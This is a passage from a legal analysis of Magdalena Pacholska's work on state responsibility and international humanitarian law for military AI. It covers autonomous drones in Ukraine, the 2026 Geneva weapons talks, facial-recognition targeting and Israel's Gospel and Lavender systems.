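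The new standard is hard to fit into ARSIWA. Under those articles, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to it, and mistake is not one of the listed circumstances, such as force majeure, that excuse a breach. The simplest solution is to make the reasonable commander standard part of the rule of distinction itself, so that an attack based on a reasonable mistake does not breach the rule. The final report is also unclear about intent. It sets intent aside when stating the standard, then calls the commander's intent crucial to whether an attack was legal. Both statements can be true only if "intent" in the second refers to what the commander was trying to hit, not to whether the commander knew the target was civilian.

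In a 2024 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Pacholska and Steven van de Put discuss reparations to individuals for violations of IHL. They call these reparations "peace facilitators" in the title. Such reparations require a violation, so the standard for judging mistaken attacks also affects who can claim them.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two incidents in Ukraine in which AI-enabled weapons killed people. Around late 2024, a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that everything in the selected area could be expected to die. In July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed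 it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but while flying without any link to a human, it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

Both incidents came after the 2022 article, so applying its definitions to them is an extension of Pacholska's argument and not her own assessment.

On the facts Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives, neither weapon was a FAWS. People chose the area at Bakhmut and the type of target in Zaporizhzhia, and there is no sign that either system changed its own rules. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to meet the other half of the FAWS definition, since nobody could have called it off, but that is also true of an artillery shell. Both weapons fit the ordinary definition of an AWS, so Pacholska's reasoning about the decision to deploy applies to them.

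The soldiers at Bakhmut were presumably lawful targets, so their deaths alone do not show a violation. The legality of the attack depends on how the people who launched the swarm knew that the area contained no civilians or soldiers too badly wounded to fight.

The Zaporizhzhia attack is more complicated because its target was probably the petrol station's tanks, not the civilians. A petrol station normally serves civilians, so under Pacholska's 2023 standard Russia would have to show that a reasonable commander would have considered the tanks a military objective. Otherwise, the attack violated the principle of distinction. If Russia could show this, the deaths would instead raise questions of proportionality and precautions, including whether it was acceptable to send an experimental drone with no human link to a place where civilians were sheltering. The attack would be easy to attribute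 to Russia if the operators belonged to its armed forces.

Russia might also blame a technical error, which lawyers traditionally do not treat as a breach of IHL. Pacholska warned in 2022 against accepting this excuse for every malfunction of military AI. She cited UN experts on Yemen, who were concerned that the Saudi-led coalition's investigators often blamed civilian deaths on technical errors while the coalition made no apparent change to its procedures.

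Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. This objection is much weaker against state responsibility than against a criminal conviction, especially after Pacholska changed her position in 2023. He also argues that nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do. But by Pacholska's reasoning, a commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets should not use it.

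His point about evidence is harder to answer. When jamming cuts a drone's link, it may be impossible to establish what the drone detected or why it struck. Placing the burden of proof on the state would help, since a state that fields a weapon without keeping adequate records would struggle to defend its use. But that works only if a court or commission can hear the case. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable, and Pacholska's account of state responsibility does not cover them.

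### The Geneva talks

States had a chance to write new rules in November 2026, at the Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the talks ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate for a treaty. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under IHL, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The resulting rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

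Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had earlier backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. But the Convention works by consensus, and Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold is highly critical of the result and points out that either country can still veto binding rules in this forum.

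One discarded draft would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". That is close to what Pacholska's work calls for, provided the text settled how IHL treats a reasonable mistake. She also predicted in 2022 that states were unlikely to adopt a comprehensive ban in the foreseeable future, and so far they have not.

The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published twelve days after the talks ended, calls for a narrower ban that would prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons. This ban would probably cover the swarm at Bakhmut, but it might not cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone's operators had sent it to destroy fuel tanks.

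## What has Pacholska argued about AI systems already used in war?

Much of the military AI in use today supports decisions rather than firing weapons, so the main legal question is how far an officer may rely on the software. Pacholska has addressed this question mainly in joint work on facial recognition and on the Israeli military's targeting systems.

### How a facial match works

In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) ask whether an army may use a person's face to decide whether to kill them. Little public information about such attacks was available when they wrote, but the US Department of Defense had bought facial recognition software for small drones by early 2023.

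The software finds a face in a photo or video, measures its features and turns them into a mathematical description called a faceprint. It then compares the faceprint with others in a database and calculates the probability that two images show the same person. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the system reports a match. A higher threshold reduces false positives, in which the system matches two different people, but increases false negatives, in which it misses the person it is looking for.

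A 2018 test shows how much the threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare photos of members of the US Congress with police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the testers had set the threshold at 80%, although it recommended 95% for police work. Rosenzweig and Pacholska knew of no public information on the thresholds that armies use. They report that accuracy can exceed 99% with photos taken for the purpose, but error rates can reach 20% or more when the subject is moving or the background is unclear.

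Even a low error rate is dangerous when the system scans many people. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, gives the example of scanning 200,000 people with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce 200 wrong matches (Andersin's figure of 2,000 is a slip). If the crowd also contained 50 wanted fighters and the system found them all, four out of five alerts would point to the wrong person. The risk is much smaller when a drone only has to confirm that one person is the expected target.

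### Targeting people by identity

Rosenzweig and Pacholska find nothing in IHL that forbids facial recognition as such, and they do not think the right to privacy rules it out. They argue that this right generally does not apply to an attack abroad during active fighting, because the attacking state does not control the area. Where the right does apply, they say it forbids only arbitrary interference and the IHL duty to verify targets takes priority.

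In a war between uniformed armies, a soldier's identity is usually irrelevant because all soldiers are targets. Facial recognition becomes useful when an army wants to kill a particular person. In examining such killings, the authors assume that the person is a lawful target, the need to act is urgent, there is no non-lethal alternative and the attack will not cause excessive harm to civilians. They then compare two operations. In one, a drone confirms the target's identity and the commander of a unit on the ground orders the attack. In the other, an armed drone finds the target alone in a secluded place, confirms the target's identity and attacks by itself.

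If the unit fires on the drone's match without checking it, the authors see no legal difference between the operations, because a human adds protection only by checking the match. For now, they consider this check the main safeguard, and probably the only one, against unreliable matches in the field. But if software comes to outperform people even in poor conditions, they see "no logical reason" to prefer human confirmation.

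This argument is too narrow, because recognising the target is only part of what a human can do. A soldier may also notice that the person is wounded or surrendering, which would make the attack unlawful even if the match were perfect. That problem doesn't arise in the example because the target is assumed to be lawful. The 97.53% benchmark for human accuracy is also weak, because it comes from a 2017 trade-press report about a company's face recognition software, not from a test of soldiers looking at drone footage.

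Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities are a harder case, because they lose their protection only while they are doing so. Identifying someone who fights occasionally doesn't help, since what matters is what the person is doing at that moment. But many states treat members of organised armed groups much like soldiers, whom the enemy may attack at any time because of their role. The authors think facial recognition suits this approach, provided the army already knows that the person is a member and has other intelligence that the person is a threat.

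Their main warning is about this second group. They describe targeting by status as arguably widespread in counter-insurgency, chiefly by the United States and France, and expect facial recognition to spread it further. An army may then fail to distinguish people who are still a threat from people who have stopped fighting. IHL does not allow an army to kill someone as punishment for past acts. Facial recognition makes this mistake easier because a person's face stays in the database after they leave the group.

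If the software picks out the wrong person, the authors see no obvious breach when that person happens to be another lawful target. If the victim is a civilian, they say legality depends on whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. They add that using software that is not reliable enough could itself breach a duty of care and make the attack indiscriminate.

Identity-based killing with AI support has since moved beyond hypothetical cases. Ynet's *The first AI war?* relays reports from 2026 that Israel tracked the bodyguards of senior Iranian officials through hacked traffic cameras in Tehran. Algorithms analysed the guards' schedules and routes before Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

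### Israel's targeting systems

Pacholska had already written about Israel's use of AI during the war in Gaza. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), a post for a law blog at the US Military Academy at West Point, she joined Tal Mimran, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco in describing several systems:

- The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends targets to military intelligence.
- Fire Factory calculates ammunition, ranks targets, assigns them and proposes a timetable.
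- Iron Dome and David's Sling intercept rockets and missiles, with AI helping Iron Dome to track threats and time its interceptions.
- Legion-X lets operators control several unmanned vehicles at once.

The post appeared on 2 February 2024, when much of the public information came from the Israeli military. The Japan Times (2023) had reported what officials said about Fire Factory and a target recommendation system, including that people approved each target and raid plan. The best-known system, Lavender, was secret until +972 Magazine revealed it that April, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research group.

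Pacholska and her co-authors classified only Iron Dome and David's Sling as autonomous weapons. They classed the Gospel as a decision-support system because commanders could reject its recommendations and had to authorise every target. But they considered it a new means of warfare that should undergo the kind of legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, and they doubted that Article 36 reflects customary law, so their call for a review was partly a recommendation.

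They dismissed press descriptions of a "mass assassination factory" as a misunderstanding of how armies and AI work, but accepted that the Gospel raised real problems. If nobody can explain why an algorithm recommended a human target, a suspected violation is harder to investigate. Commanders may also trust a recommendation too readily, especially in heavy fighting. The authors wanted training to account for this tendency, known as automation bias.

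The post describes the official procedure well, but its evidence is weak. A rule that a commander must approve each target does not show how much the commander checked.

### Where Andersin disagrees

Andersin's study concerns Lavender, which reportedly scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The study relies mainly on intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender had marked 37,000 people in the first six weeks of the war, with an error rate of about 10%. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, and sometimes the only check was whether the target was male. Another system, Where's Daddy?, signalled when a suspect had entered the family home.

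The Israeli military denies that it uses Lavender to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and says it assesses each strike individually. Andersin acknowledges that the reports are hard to verify. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* also urges caution about what these systems can do, because much about them is classified.

The factual disagreement with Pacholska's post is therefore smaller than it looks. The post concentrates on the Gospel, which according to Andersin marks buildings, while Lavender marks people. In both accounts humans approve the targets, but the accounts differ on whether that approval was a serious check. The officers' testimony is anonymous, but it is more direct evidence on this point than a description of the procedure.

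Andersin and Pacholska both hold the commander legally responsible and worry about automation bias. Andersin calculates that 3,700 people were unlawfully targeted if the error rate was correct and the army attacked everyone on the list. Under Pacholska's approach, the error rate alone cannot show that these attacks were unlawful, because an attack based on a reasonable mistake may be lawful. But a commander who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong can hardly claim that checking a target for 20 seconds is doing everything feasible to verify it. If the reports are accurate, many of these attacks would be unlawful under Pacholska's standard.

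They also disagree about how new the problem is. Andersin argues that the speed and scale of these systems raise "unique legal concerns", and proposes slowing down decisions and limiting the systems' use where many civilians are present. I2 RAMP concluded that military AI creates no intrinsically unique legal problems. The 20-second review supports Pacholska, since the existing duty to verify a target covers it. Scale still affects how that duty applies. An army that chooses to generate targets faster than its staff can check them should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse.

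Rosenzweig and Pacholska call data collection the main legal risk of facial recognition, but say that IHL does not regulate it apart from the Article 36 review. In a later Lieber Institute post, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin cites reports that Palestinians had to undergo face scans at checkpoints, and argues that this may violate Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids coercing protected persons to obtain information. The argument depends on whether a face scan counts as "information", which is unsettled, but Rosenzweig and Pacholska dismissed the possibility of IHL limits too quickly.

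Israel has meanwhile expanded its use of AI. According to Calcalist's *From drones to warnings*, the military set up a dedicated AI division after its first direct war with Iran and then used AI to plan missions and detect drones in a second campaign.

### Can software calculate proportionality?

Even after a target is verified, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive. In *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), Pacholska, Zurek, Woodcock and van Engers present a model that weighs this harm against the expected military advantage. They designed it for decision-support systems, so the commander still decides whether to attack. They also discuss whether a user could understand the model's output and how it fits the "reasonable commander" standard.

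Software can help estimate civilian casualties. According to the NZ Herald, Israel does this by combining drone images with mobile phone signals. But someone has to decide how to weigh that estimate against the value of destroying a command post. Andersin cites a 2020 study in which military and academic experts could not agree on the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths. A model can apply a chosen weighting consistently, but that doesn't show the weighting was right.

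The same casualty estimate could lead to opposite decisions depending on that choice, as Israeli practice illustrates. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told reporters that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. The NZ Herald reports that in the Gaza war the figure rose to about 15 for a low-level target.

Pacholska's three co-authors later took the work in different directions. Woodcock concluded that decision-support systems cannot yet make the value judgments that proportionality requires, according to the Asser Institute (2023). *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) outlines a control framework for autonomous devices. Pacholska was not an author of that paper, so the 2022 model is not evidence that she would leave proportionality judgments to a machine.

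### Beyond autonomous weapons

International talks have long concentrated on weapons, which leaves out systems such as the Gospel. Pacholska and five co-authors called for regulatory debates to cover all military uses of AI, particularly decision support, in *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (Boutin, Klonowska and colleagues, 2023). They proposed analysing these systems by their effect on human agency, the main theme of the DILEMA project.

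The UN General Assembly took a similarly broad approach in its December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that future talks consider how precautions in attack apply to military AI. Those talks would then include the dispute over Lavender, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover.

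Trabucco and Pacholska (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, introduced eleven posts on the law blog Opinio Juris by contributors they had deliberately chosen because they disagreed. A retired US general, for example, proposed a five-level ranking of risks, while another author wanted to treat AI-powered drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. The editors identified unintended attacks and their legal consequences as the crux of responsible military AI, which is also the central problem in Pacholska's work on state responsibility.

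### The three findings of I2 RAMP

The final report on CORDIS lists three main findings from her three-year project but does not link them to particular publications. The first probably appears in "Autonomous Weapons", her chapter in the *Research Handbook on Law and Technology* (2023), but the other publications also help to test the findings.

According to the first finding, there is no agreed line between automated and autonomous systems, and the choice of label is subjective. Pacholska's own work illustrates this. She and Rosenzweig call the drone that attacks by itself "highly automated", although it would also fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, while the West Point post classifies Iron Dome as autonomous. The finding is a good reason not to make a weapon's legality depend on the label, but states can still regulate specific features, such as whether a person can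 cancel an attack.

The second finding, that AI-enabled weapons are "often more compliant" with IHL than those they replaced, has much less support. CORDIS gives no data for it. The most concrete figure in the related publications comes from the West Point post, which credits AI with raising Iron Dome's success rate above 90%, but shooting down rockets hardly tests whether a weapon can tell civilians from fighters. The facial recognition article claims only that the technology could improve compliance if armies use it properly.

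Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that humanitarian claims for AI "sit uneasily" with reports from Gaza that decision-support systems increased civilian harm. These reports do not directly refute the finding, because the systems they describe are not weapons, and they do not show what would have happened without AI, which GRIP considers impossible to know. The finding is a plausible hypothesis about some weapons. To support it, researchers would need to compare similar attacks with old and new weapons, including how well the attackers verified their targets.

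The third finding, as printed, is that human control over every step of the kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, is "either legally required to ensure accountability or ethically superior". This contradicts much of Pacholska's other work. She and Rosenzweig would drop human confirmation once machines became more accurate, and in the West Point post she and her co-authors criticised "glorifying human attributes". According to the same CORDIS report, commanders and states are responsible whether or not their systems use AI, so accountability would not require human control at every step.

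The sentence most likely contains a drafting error that turned "neither ... nor" into "either ... or". That would fit the other two findings and her publications, but it is an inference, and the printed sentence is not a reliable source for her settled view. Human control would still matter to her under the corrected version. In the 2022 article she found a breach where a weapon fired without a human check that was feasible, and in 2025 she still considered a human check the main safeguard against false matches. Her position is better described as requiring human control where it is needed to verify a target, not at every step.
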